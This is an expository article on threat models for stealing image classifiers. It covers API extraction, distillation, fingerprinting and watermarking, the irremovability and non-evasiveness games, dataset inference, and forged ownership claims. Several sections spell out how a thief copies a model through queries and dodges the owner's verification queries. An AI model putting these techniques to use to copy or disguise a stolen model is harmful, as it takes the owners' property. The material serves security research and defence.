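# The threat model for stealing machine learning models: what the attacker wants, sees and lacks

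## Background: how a trained model can be copied

Model stealing means deriving a copy of a trained machine learning model, exact or not, without its owner's consent. A thief who takes the file with the model's parameters and alters it has stolen the model, and so has a customer who buys the model's answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. Image classifiers have been studied more than any other kind of target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) gathered 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, and 47 of them attack image classifiers. Owners can seldom prevent copying, so much of the work on defence tries to help them find out where a suspicious product already on sale came from. Any claim that a test can settle this depends on assumptions about the thief. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial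 Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) presented one set of assumptions, which *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a review with experiments, widened.

### What a classifier does and what a customer sees

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. Take a company that sells an image classifier with ten classes, among them cat, dog and truck. The classifier is a deep neural network, that is, a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. The last layer yields one score z per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

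p(class i) = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

With three classes and scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%.

Training sets the parameters using labelled examples, which are images paired with a ground-truth label, the correct answer that someone has established independently of the model. A loss function measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the labels. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so the scores above give a loss of 0.05 if the photograph shows a cat and 3.06 if it shows a dog. Gradient descent then repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

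Researchers in this field often use CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) trained a network for 200 passes over 50,000 of the images and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The network mislabelled 8.04% of the test images, so its test accuracy, the share of unseen images it labels correctly, was about 92%. Suppose the company's classifier does equally well.

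The company runs the classifier on its own servers instead of giving customers a copy, and sells access through an API, an interface that takes an image from a customer's program and returns an answer. This arrangement is called machine learning as a service, and customers typically pay per query (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). The answer may be a bare label ("cat") or the probability of every class. Some services add an explanation that highlights the regions of the image that most influenced the result, but none of these answers contains the model's parameters.

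### Source, surrogate and reference models

The company's classifier is the *source model*. A *surrogate model* is derived from it, either by altering its parameters or by training a new model on its outputs. A *reference model* performs the same task but was developed without any access to the source model, for example by a rival firm that paid for its own labels and trained its own network.

The thief and the rival may both end up selling a ten-class classifier with 91% accuracy, so the owner cannot use accuracy to tell which of them copied. Lukas and colleagues point out that a reference model, like the rival's, is trained to match the ground truth, while a surrogate, like the thief's, is trained to match the source model's answers, which are sometimes wrong. The company's classifier errs on roughly 800 of the 10,000 test images, and a thief who trains on its answers to similar photographs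 trains on the same kind of mistake. Some photographs are hard for any classifier, so the rival's mistakes will also overlap with the company's, though probably less than the thief's will. Detection therefore has to rely on how much the mistakes overlap.

### Two routes to a surrogate

*Model modification* starts from the source model's own parameters, which an attacker may obtain through malware or from an insider, among other ways (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019, *IPGuard*). Selling the stolen model unchanged would be risky, so the attacker first alters it, for instance by fine-tuning (some further training) or pruning (setting part of the weights to zero). The altered model can work about as well as the original even though its parameters no longer match. An attacker with the parameters can also leave them unchanged and blur or compress each customer's image before classifying it, hoping to disrupt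 the owner's test. Lukas and colleagues (2021) count such preprocessing as a separate category of attack.

In *model extraction*, an attacker trains a separate model on the source model's outputs, and an ordinary customer account can be enough to do it. The attacker submits unlabelled photographs, records the answers, and trains a new network on the photographs, using the answers as labels. The queries can be cheap. At Google's minimum 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, answers for 50,000 photographs would have cost $25.

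*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gave an early systematic demonstration that extraction works against commercial services. Its simplest attack solves a set of linear equations. Logistic regression, a small model with one weight per input feature and one constant, reports a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + β))). This can be rearranged as ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is linear in the unknown weights w and constant β. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries will almost always determine them. On Amazon's service, the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds to recover a model trained on images of digits. Decision trees on a service called BigML required a different method, which took 1,150 queries in one case and 4,013 in another. All four copies reported from the two services agreed with the original on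 every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, but they attacked them through the same interfaces that paying customers used.

An obvious countermeasure is to return only the label, without the probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models that did this, building on an earlier algorithm by Lowd and Meek for simple two-class models. For several types of model, their copies still matched the targets on more than 99% of the input space, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as those that used probabilities. These were small models by present standards. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the largest group of later attacks trains a substitute to behave like the original rather than trying to recover its exact parameters.

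Training one model on another's answers is also a legitimate engineering technique, known as *knowledge distillation*. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a large network (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) that needs less computation to run. The student trains on the teacher's full list of probabilities, because even the tiny ones carry information. For example, a good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a slim chance of being a garbage truck and a far slimmer one of being a carrot. To raise the small probabilities, the method divides all scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 5, the scores in the cat example give 52%, 29% and 19%. In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors, a small network with ordinary training made 146, and a small network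 also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

These results explain much of the appeal of extraction. A student model can learn more per image from a good model's probabilities than from plain labels, and Hinton and colleagues note that its training data can be entirely unlabelled. Distillation in the strict sense softens the teacher's internal scores, so the 2021 study by Lukas and colleagues lists it as an attack that requires the parameters. A customer without the parameters can instead train a model from scratch on the probabilities that the API returns.

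Researchers use the word "extraction" differently. Both papers by Lukas and his co-authors count distillation by someone who already has the parameters as extraction, but many others reserve the word for copying through queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines model extraction as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues say it typically involves black-box queries, and Oliynyk and colleagues use "model stealing" and "model extraction" interchangeably for attacks through an API. A claim that a defence protects against "model extraction" may therefore not cover a leaked parameter file.

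### Why owners look for copies afterwards

A company that sells a model's answers must give them to its customers, and an extraction attack needs nothing more. Lukas and colleagues conclude in the 2019 paper that a provider cannot prevent users from deriving surrogates. This slightly overstates the case, since a provider can make extraction slower and more expensive. Zhao and colleagues list the usual defenses as monitoring queries for suspicious patterns, adding noise to the outputs, and restricting access. But these defenses trade away some quality of service for honest customers, and the experiment with bare labels shows that an attacker can still do a lot with reduced outputs.

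Owners therefore turn to detection. The 2021 study by Lukas and colleagues calls it a powerful deterrent, which assumes that the copier faces consequences when an owner finds a copy. Cao and colleagues expect the owner to collect further evidence and perhaps to sue. But Oliynyk and colleagues write that the law protects models as trade secrets, and they conclude that an owner has no legal protection once a model has leaked. A contract that forbids redistribution, which is the restriction Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum have in mind, may give the owner a stronger claim against the customer who signed it.

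Two kinds of evidence can link a suspect model to its source. A *watermark* is an identifying signal that the owner puts into a model, usually during training, or into the model's outputs. The owner later uses a secret key to look for the signal in a suspect model. A *fingerprint* is a set of inputs and the source model's answers to them, which the owner takes from the finished model without changing it. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the same inputs and counts how many answers match.

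Uchida and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to embed a watermark in a deep neural network. They wrote a 256-bit message into the weights of one layer by adding a term to the loss function during training. Their best watermarked network had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% without a watermark, so a watermark does not always reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues, who were promoting fingerprints, claim that it inevitably does, and cite a loss of half a percentage point from only 20 watermark images in a model for ImageNet, a large image collection. Fingerprints have one clear practical advantage, since an owner can take one from a model that has been on sale for years without retraining it.

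Work on image models still uses the distinction, and *UniReFP* (2026) draws it in much the same way. Work on language models uses the terms less consistently. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a secret trigger that elicits a set response was called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for both families.

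### What a threat model specifies

A threat model sets out the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. It specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and the limits of those resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, either no experiment can refute a claim of security or almost any experiment can. The paper is about inputs altered to make a model err, but this reasoning applies equally to theft.

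Suppose the company's fingerprint identifies every copy that a customer trains on the API's answers, but fails once an employee steals the parameters and fine-tunes them. If the company claimed protection only against customers, the employee has shown how little the claim covers but has not refuted it. Carlini and colleagues regard such a result as useful research, but not as a break of the defence. Many papers on model stealing leave their threat model vague. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the 47 papers on image classifiers stated one explicitly, and they had to reconstruct most of the others from the experiments.

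Lukas and colleagues stated their threat model in a paper that first appeared in 2019 and was formally published in 2021. Their attacker wants a surrogate model that is about as accurate as the source model but that the owner's test does not detect. This attacker may have the source model's parameters, unlimited computing power and unlabelled images of the kind the source model was trained on, but only a limited number of ground-truth labels. The owner has full access to the source model but can only send the suspect model a limited number of queries. Another 2021 study by Lukas and colleagues applied the same core assumptions to watermarks and widened them. It covers attackers who have only the API as well as those who have the parameters, lets some attackers use labelled images from a different distribution, and adds a secondary goal of spending as little as possible on the theft.

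## The attacker's goal: equal accuracy without being recognised

A thief needs a single model that meets both conditions in Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint paper. Its test accuracy must be similar to the original's, and it must escape the owner's verification. Either condition is easy to meet alone. An exact copy of the company's classifier is 92% accurate, but it gives the same answer as the original to every input, so the owner will recognise it at once. A ten-class network with random weights will escape verification, but it labels only about one image in ten correctly.

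### How much accuracy a thief can afford to lose

In their later study of watermarks, Lukas and colleagues define the accuracy of a model M on a set D of labelled test images as

acc(M, D) = Pr[M's highest-scoring class for x is y], for (x, y) drawn from D

and the stealing loss as

stealing loss = acc(source model, D) − acc(surrogate, D)

If the company's model scores 92% and the thief's copy scores 91%, the stealing loss is one percentage point. The loss is negative when the copy scores higher than its source model, as happened in the fingerprint experiments, where one copy scored 90.88% and its source scored 89.30%.

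The two papers set different thresholds for "about as well". In the watermark study, a copy may lose up to five percentage points of accuracy. In the fingerprint paper, a surrogate has to reach 85.55% on CIFAR-10, which is 3.75 points below the source model. One extraction attack there produced a copy with 84.55% accuracy, which fails under that rule but would have passed under the five-point limit. A five-point loss can also mean a large increase in errors. If the company's classifier mislabels 8% of images, the copy may mislabel 13%, over 60% more, and whether customers would accept that depends on the price.

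The watermark study also combines the two conditions into one payoff, which equals the surrogate's test accuracy if the attack meets both conditions and zero otherwise. Once a copy's score is below the owner's decision threshold, the thief therefore gains nothing by lowering it further and should put any remaining effort into accuracy.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Test accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, contrast it with *fidelity*, which compares the surrogate with the source model:

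fidelity = Pr[surrogate's label for x = source model's label for x], for x drawn from a chosen distribution of inputs

The correct label does not appear in this formula, so a surrogate gains fidelity when it repeats the source model's mistakes. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020), a blog post, illustrates the conflict between fidelity and accuracy with a straight line that has to separate crosses from dots. The source model's line leaves two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A second line that misplaces the same four points has perfect fidelity on this data. A third line that separates every point correctly has perfect accuracy but lower fidelity.

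Which line an attacker prefers depends on the motive. Jagielski and Papernot distinguish *theft*, where the attacker wants to stop paying for the API or to make money from the copy, from *reconnaissance*, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. A reconnaissance attacker might search the copy for altered images that fool it and then try them on the original, or use the copy to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Both attacks work better when the copy closely matches the original, including its mistakes. But this attacker may never show the copy to anyone, which would leave the owner with nothing to test.

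Lukas and his co-authors consider a thief who deploys the copy publicly. Fidelity is a disadvantage for this thief because every inherited mistake lowers the copy's accuracy and gives the owner evidence. In the extreme case, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, the copy matches the source model on all possible inputs. For a thief who has to pass verification, such a copy is no better than a stolen parameter file.

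Two models with equal accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. Suppose the company's classifier and the copy each mislabel 800 of 10,000 test images. They agree on all 10,000 images if they make identical mistakes, and on 8,400 if they have no mistakes in common. So fidelity can be anywhere from 84% to 100% even though the stealing loss is zero. An honest rival's model with the same accuracy also falls in that range, and the thief wants a copy that looks no more similar to the company's classifier than the rival's model does.

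Training on the source model's answers pulls the copy the other way, though less strongly than one might expect. A little algebra on the two definitions gives

fidelity − surrogate's accuracy = (share of inputs where the surrogate repeats the source's wrong answer) − (share where it corrects the source)

In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 queries and a set of unlabelled images to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.75% accurate. The copies reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity, which is the rate of agreement with the source model. If both figures describe the same copy, it repeated the source's mistakes on only 0.7% more of the images than it corrected them. Since the source was wrong on 4.25% of the images, the copy can have repeated its mistakes on at most about 2.5%. It therefore failed to reproduce at least two-fifths of the source's mistakes, even though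 the experiment made no attempt to disguise the copy.

Agreement on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence of copying. A larger experiment in the same paper used a source classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. It compared two networks of the same design, a reference model trained on the public ImageNet labels and a surrogate trained on the source's answers. By a lenient measure that looks at the top five classes, the reference model agreed with the source on 95.11% of test images and the surrogate on 96.24%, a difference of about one image in 100.

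Arbitrary *adversarial examples*, which are images with small alterations designed to make a classifier err, would not serve the owner much better. Jagielski and colleagues made ten copies of a classifier of small clothing pictures, training each on the same set of its answers and changing only the random choices made during training. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of test images but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples. When two copies disagree on an image, at least one of them must differ from the source model. The owner needs rarer inputs, on which copies still match the source model but independently trained models do not.

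### How the owner tests a suspect

The fingerprint scheme of Lukas and colleagues searches for such inputs and consists of two algorithms. One of them, Generate, takes the source model and its training data. It returns a fingerprint, which is a secret set of n inputs, and a verification key, which lists the source model's outputs for those inputs. The inputs are adversarial examples that the owner selects because they fool surrogates but tend not to fool reference models in the same way.

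Verify takes the key and a suspect model's answers to the same inputs. It works as follows:

1. The owner sends the n inputs to the suspect's public interface and records the labels.
2. The owner counts the share of labels that differ from the key. This is the error rate.
3. If the decision threshold is ρ, the owner compares the error rate with 1 − ρ. A higher error rate means that the suspect counts as a reference model, and Verify outputs 0. Otherwise the suspect counts as a surrogate, and Verify outputs 1.

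With a threshold of 75%, a suspect model may differ from the key on up to 25 of 100 inputs and still count as a surrogate.

Lukas and colleagues found their thresholds by experiment, and the right value depends on how strongly the owner alters the images. With the smallest alterations they tried, surrogates gave the source's answer 85% of the time on average and reference models 42%, and the threshold was 63%. With the largest, surrogates averaged 98% and reference models 75%, and the threshold was 87%. Both thresholds lie roughly midway between the two averages. The 75% threshold is for a fairly small alteration, which they used for most of their CIFAR-10 results.

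Reference models often match the key even though they have copied nothing. Guessing at random among ten classes would match it 10% of the time, but reference models matched it more than half the time at the 75% setting. This is partly because many fingerprint images push a photograph towards a similar class, such as from cat to dog or from automobile to truck, and a classifier that gets an altered cat wrong is likely to label it a dog anyway. The researchers also found that models trained on the same dataset tend to share weaknesses. A 55% match is therefore not proof of theft, even though chance would give only 10%.

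### The irremovability game

Cryptographers often state a security claim as a game with a fixed winning condition. Lukas and colleagues use a four-step game of this kind to express *irremovability*, the property that no attacker can derive a surrogate that verification misjudges.

1. The owner trains a source model and runs Generate on it.
2. The attacker derives a surrogate from the source model. Separately, someone trains a reference model on ground-truth labels.
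3. A fair coin, b, decides which model the owner receives: the reference model if b = 0, the surrogate if b = 1.
4. The owner runs Verify. The attacker wins if Pr[Verify = b] ≈ 0.5, that is, if the owner is right about half the time.

The probability in the last step is an average of two rates:

Pr[Verify = b] = ½ × (share of surrogates recognised) + ½ × (share of reference models cleared)

A perfect test scores 1. If the test misses all of the attacker's surrogates and never flags a reference model, the score is 0 + ½ = 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

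The watermark study uses almost the same game, but Lukas and colleagues let the attacker win if the owner is right with probability *at most* 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. This fixes a gap in the earlier condition, which required a probability of "about half". Their watermark thresholds are set so that about 5% of unmarked models would count as marked. If every surrogate escapes such a test, the owner is right with probability 0 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.475. An attacker can hardly do better, yet 0.475 is only loosely "about half". If the owner accuses 30% of reference models and recognises only 10% of surrogates, the probability falls to 0.4, and the attacker might not have won under the earlier wording. The later condition counts both cases as wins. Its tolerance also covers an attacker who is occasionally caught. If one surrogate in ten fails to escape in the first case, the probability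 rises to 0.525, which is a win for any ε of at least 0.025.

Neither winning condition requires the attacker's model to be accurate. An attacker who ignores the source model and submits a network with random weights wins both games as written, because the owner will correctly find no resemblance. Both papers rule this out elsewhere by counting an attack as successful only if the surrogate is accurate, so the game alone covers only half of the attacker's goal.

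### Spotting the owner's questions

A thief can also avoid recognition without changing the copied model. Lukas and colleagues cite Hitaj and Mancini, who showed that a thief can watch for the owner's test queries and refuse them or answer with random labels. The copy's real answers would still match the fingerprint, but the owner never sees them.

The corresponding property is *non-evasiveness*, which is defined by its own game. The owner again trains a model and generates a fingerprint, and the attacker trains a detector. A coin flip then determines whether the attacker receives inputs from the fingerprint or other adversarial examples with alterations of at most a given size. The attacker wins if the detector classifies the inputs correctly with probability greater than 0.5 + ε.

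This game does not quite match the property it is supposed to define. According to the paper's text, fingerprint inputs should be hard to separate from benign data, meaning the ordinary photographs that customers send, but the game tests whether they can be separated from another set of adversarial examples. A detector that recognises every adversarial example but cannot tell one kind from another would lose the game. It would still be very useful to the thief, because honest customers seldom send adversarial examples.

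Lukas and colleagues trained a detector to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones and tried it on the fingerprint. When the fingerprint images had small alterations, the detector reached an AUC of 0.67. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random fingerprint image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They judge this too unreliable for a thief to use. Few requests would contain the fingerprint, and a detector sensitive enough to catch most of it would turn away many honest customers.

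But a thief need not detect most of the test inputs. Suppose a copy is 92% accurate, like the source, and would match the key on 85 of 100 test inputs. Suppose also that the detector flags one test input in five and one ordinary image in twenty, and that the thief answers flagged images at random. The expected number of matches then falls to 80 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.10 = 70, below the 75% threshold. Customers get 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 10% = 87.9% accuracy, so the stealing loss is 4.1 points, narrowly within the five-point limit. An AUC of 0.67 neither establishes nor rules out a detector with these two rates, because it averages over every possible setting.

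### Two kinds of error from one threshold

The owner can err by missing a surrogate or by accusing a reference model. Suppose that the fingerprint has 100 inputs, that a reference model matches the key on each with probability 55% and a surrogate with probability 85%, and that the answers are independent. The 30-point gap is about what Lukas and colleagues measured between well-trained models of the two kinds. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of about 5 for a reference model, and a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of about 3.6 for a surrogate.

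At the 75% threshold, a false accusation requires at least 75 matches from a reference model:

Pr[false accusation] = sum over k from 75 to 100 of C(100, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(100−k) ≈ 0.00003

A miss requires 74 matches or fewer from a surrogate:

Pr[miss] = sum over k from 0 to 74 of C(100, k) × 0.85^k × 0.15^(100−k) ≈ 0.003

Moving the threshold by five points in either direction trades one error for the other.

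| Threshold | Reference model wrongly accused | Surrogate missed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 650 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 340 |
| 80% | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 15 |

These reassuring numbers depend heavily on the independence assumption. The fingerprint inputs all come from the same procedure, and many rely on the same few confusions between classes. If a rival's classifier happens to confuse cats with dogs in the same way as the company's, it will match on a whole group of inputs at once. Some reference models will therefore have a higher underlying match rate than others, and testing more inputs of the same kind will not average this out.

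Results in the fingerprint paper suggest that such differences are real. Lukas and colleagues report that, on a 100-class version of ImageNet, agreement among reference models ranged from 34% to 61% across five architectures. If all five had the same underlying rate and the fingerprint had 100 inputs, chance would typically shift each result by about five points, so a 27-point spread would be very unlikely.

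If half of the reference models match at 45% and half at 65%, the average is still 55%, but the chance of a false accusation at the 75% threshold rises from 1 in 35,000 to about 1 in 95. Roughly half of the owner's accusations will then be against innocent firms if one suspect in a hundred is a surrogate.

Lukas and colleagues set the threshold more formally in the watermark study. For each scheme, they generated 100 random watermark keys and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They then fitted a normal distribution to the number of matches and set the threshold at a p-value of 0.05. They assume that the models and keys are independent draws from one distribution. But the 3,000 pairs of key and model on CIFAR-10 include only 30 models, all from one laboratory, and a rival's model may be trained on different data with a different method.

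A 5% error rate is reasonable for comparing watermarking schemes, the purpose it was chosen for. It would be a poor standard for lawsuits, because an owner who checked 14 innocent products would have about an even chance of accusing at least one of them.

### When an honest owner accuses the wrong firm

Lukas and colleagues call the protection of innocent models *integrity*, meaning that a reference model should not appear to carry the source model's watermark. They point out that, for watermarks that carry no information beyond their own presence, robustness is trivial to achieve without integrity, because a procedure that always reports a watermark never misses a stolen model.

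Some watermarking schemes are more likely than others to flag an independent model as a copy. One watermark in the study, Frontier Stitching, trains the source model to label a set of adversarial examples correctly. Most unmarked models get many of these wrong, so the owner treats correct answers as the sign of a copy. But a rival may train its own model to resist adversarial examples, as many developers do for safety, and that model will then get more of them right without copying anything. The threshold for this scheme was 53% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet, but no fixed threshold protects a rival whose model is better trained than those used to set it.

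*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) argues that every stolen copy of a model contains some information from the original's training set, however the thief made the copy. Classifiers tend to place their training examples far from the boundaries with neighbouring classes, so flipping the label takes a larger change to the input. The owner, who has the private training set, can test whether a suspect model places the owner's examples unusually far from those boundaries.

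The owner first measures this distance in the source model for some private training examples and some outside examples. The owner then trains a small regression model on these measurements to score how likely an example is to come from the training set. Next, the owner measures the same examples in the suspect model, computes their scores, and runs a statistical test for a difference between the two groups. If the owner has access to the suspect model's parameters, for instance in a court case, they can find the distances by gradient descent. A second method needs only the labels that the suspect model returns.

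Under the formal definition, the owner may reveal at most m private examples and must either prove the use of private knowledge with a false positive rate below a chosen α or return "inconclusive". This is more cautious than Verify, which must label every suspect as either a surrogate or a reference model. Maini and colleagues report more than 99% confidence on four image datasets while revealing only 50 training examples. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that judging one example at a time becomes no better than chance as the training set grows, while a test that combines the whole set keeps its power.

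However, the bound does not cover every innocent firm. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, note that dataset inference treats a model as stolen if it was trained on the same data as the source model, even if its developer never accessed the source model. Two firms that license the same photographs could each accuse the other. The reference models in the CIFAR-10 fingerprint experiments would also count as stolen, because they learned from the same images as the source model. A positive result is therefore evidence about which data the suspect used, and the owner still has to show that the suspect had no other lawful way to get that data. In a talk titled *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan cites later work from his own group and says that dataset inference can produce false positives and false negatives under certain conditions.

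### When the owner is the cheat

All of these error rates assume that the owner is honest. In the irremovability game, the owner runs Generate honestly in the first step, and the game does not measure what happens if the owner cheats. Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who wants to claim a rival's independently trained model. The accuser chooses inputs and labels, and a judge compares those labels with the suspect model's answers, so the accuser tries to choose inputs for which they will match.

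The usual safeguard against false claims is a timestamp. Before any dispute, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment, a sealed digital record of the model and the test inputs that nobody can change later. This stops an accuser from waiting for a rival's product to appear and then tailoring the inputs to it. Asokan, who co-wrote the false-claims paper, describes timestamping as the only defence in earlier work.

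It fails because some adversarial examples are *transferable*, meaning that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others trained for the same task, including ones trained later. The accuser can cheat with the fingerprint of Lukas and his co-authors by leaving out the step that rejects inputs on which reference models also err. Liu and colleagues strengthened the effect by training several extra independent models and looking for alterations that fooled all of them.

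The researchers tested this attack on six schemes, using 100 inputs each time, and considered three ways for the judge to set the threshold. The judge can use the highest match among independent models, but this threshold is low and makes false claims easy. Using the lowest match among extracted models sets a high threshold, which lets more thieves escape detection. The mixed method averages over both groups, and the researchers consider it the most sensible in practice. For the fingerprint, the forged inputs exceeded even the high threshold.

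| Innocent suspect | Mixed threshold | Threshold from extracted models | Forged match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
| Ten-class ImageNet classifier | 30.0% | 46.0% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 28.5% | 36.0% | 68.4% |

In the first two rows, the suspect had a different architecture from the accuser's model and shared none of its training images. The CIFAR-10 result also exceeds every threshold that Lukas and his co-authors list for that dataset. Dataset inference also failed on Rekognition, a commercial service that detects features of faces, although the researchers knew nothing about its architecture or training data. With unaltered examples, the test gave an effect size of 0.0, which suggests that the service had not used the accuser's data. After the researchers subtly altered the supposed training examples, the normalised effect size was 99.9%.

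With the mixed threshold, false claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three datasets. With the stricter one, a single watermarking scheme resisted them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its threshold there was 100%, so a real thief could escape detection by changing one answer. The attack also takes little computation. On CIFAR-10, ten extra models took 18 minutes each and the forged fingerprint under 14 minutes, for a total of about three and a quarter hours on one graphics processor. Under the mixed threshold, an accuser whose own model had 75% accuracy could claim a rival's model with 86.3%.

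Liu and colleagues discuss several remedies, most of which give the judge more work. The judge could demand a cryptographic proof that the accuser generated the inputs by the prescribed method. For a fingerprint, the proof would also have to cover the training of the source model, which the accuser could otherwise manipulate, and this would take a prohibitive amount of computation. For a watermark, the proof cannot show that the accuser picked the initial images honestly.

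More simply, the judge can train a few independent models and test them with the accuser's inputs. If all of them also test as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser might use repeated disputes to probe the judge's models and learn to make inputs that don't flag them, so the researchers suggest limiting the number of claims or raising their cost.

The judge could also generate the test inputs. This suits fingerprints, because the judge only has to act after a dispute arises. A watermark would need the judge's involvement before every deployment, which Asokan calls a bottleneck. Judge-generated inputs do not help with dataset inference, because the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand.

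Finally, an innocent firm can protect itself against a false claim by training its model to resist adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the forged match dropped from 94.3% to 32.5%, well below the mixed threshold for the fingerprint, while the model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. However, the same kind of training, done from scratch on the source model's answers, also removes the fingerprint from a stolen copy, so a low match from a resistant model is only weak evidence that its developer is innocent.

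## What white-box and black-box attackers hold

An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's architecture and parameters. *Black-box access* only lets an attacker send inputs and read outputs. A thief who wants to prune or fine-tune a company's classifier needs the file with its parameters, while one who removes the fingerprint by training a resistant copy from scratch needs only suitable images and the answers that the company's API returns. Attackers with the same kind of access, especially black-box access, differ so much that an owner can learn little about the danger from the label.

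### The dimensions of access

Parameters are only one of the things an attacker may hold. An attacker can know the architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) without knowing any of the weights, perhaps because the company described it in a talk. An API may return only the top label, the probability of every class, or an explanation as well. The attacker may have photographs like those the company trained on, photographs of something else, or none. Prices and monitoring limit the number of queries, and hardware limits how many networks the attacker can train.

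Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 attacks on image classifiers by three of these dimensions. The attacker's data can come from the source model's own distribution, from a different distribution in the same subject area, or from an unrelated area, or the attacker can have no real data. The output can be labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients, and the copy can have the same architecture as the original or a different one. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 scenarios, all of which usually assume black-box access. Six scenarios had no papers, and none had more than 11. Because they consider a comparison meaningful only within one scenario, most of the published attacks cannot be ranked against each other.

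This grid leaves out the number of queries and any pre-trained model the attacker uses. The maximum number of queries ranged from under 10,000 to over a million across papers, but the researchers set that limit, so an attack may have needed fewer. An attacker can also start from a public network pre-trained on other images, but papers report this so irregularly that the reviewers dropped it from their comparison. Some "data-free" attacks generate their images with a public model that was trained on real photographs.

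How much a black-box attacker learns from each query depends on the kind of output the service returns. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. It found the term "black-box" applied both to services that return only a label and to services that return the full gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. For a linear model w·x + β, the gradient is w, so one query yields every weight. The attack on logistic regression saw only probabilities and needed a separate query for every unknown.

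Gradients also help attackers copy neural networks. In an experiment by Milli and others, described in a review by Oksuz and colleagues, a copy of a convolutional network for handwritten digits needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. Each gradient contains one number for each of the image's 784 pixels, so ten gradients provide 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 labels provide only 1,000 digits. Withdrawing the explanations does not fully remove this advantage. In another study in the review, attackers kept part of it by computing their own explanations from the target's predictions.

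To make attacks comparable, Oksuz and colleagues propose describing each by six items: the goal, knowledge of the model, the prediction output, how the attacker obtains explanations, auxiliary data, and the query budget, including whether later queries can depend on earlier answers. The list does not include computing power. In the watermark study, Lukas and colleagues assume unlimited computing power but still time every attack. They call an attack fast if it takes less than a quarter of the time needed to train an unmarked model from scratch, and slow if it takes more than three quarters.

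*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) assumes a black-box attacker who sees only the target's top label for each image, has no real images, does not know the architecture and wants to make few queries. This attacker trains one network to invent images and others to imitate the target's answers to them. Such attacks can still take millions of queries. An earlier one on a CIFAR-10 classifier produced a copy with 51.43% accuracy when stopped after 7.4 million queries, and one with 74.10% when stopped after 8.8 million. Without real images to test on, the attacker cannot tell which copy is better. At Google's 2016 price, the 8.8 million queries would have cost $4,400.

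At the other extreme, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a single attacker in *MER-Inspector* every capability that earlier black-box attacks had assumed. This attacker sees all the probabilities, has every training image without its label, knows the architecture and the random starting weights, and can send unlimited queries. They expect the attacker to come close to the best possible fidelity but not to reproduce the source model perfectly. The attacker lacks the ground-truth labels used to train the source model and cannot exactly match the settings and hardware that also affect training.

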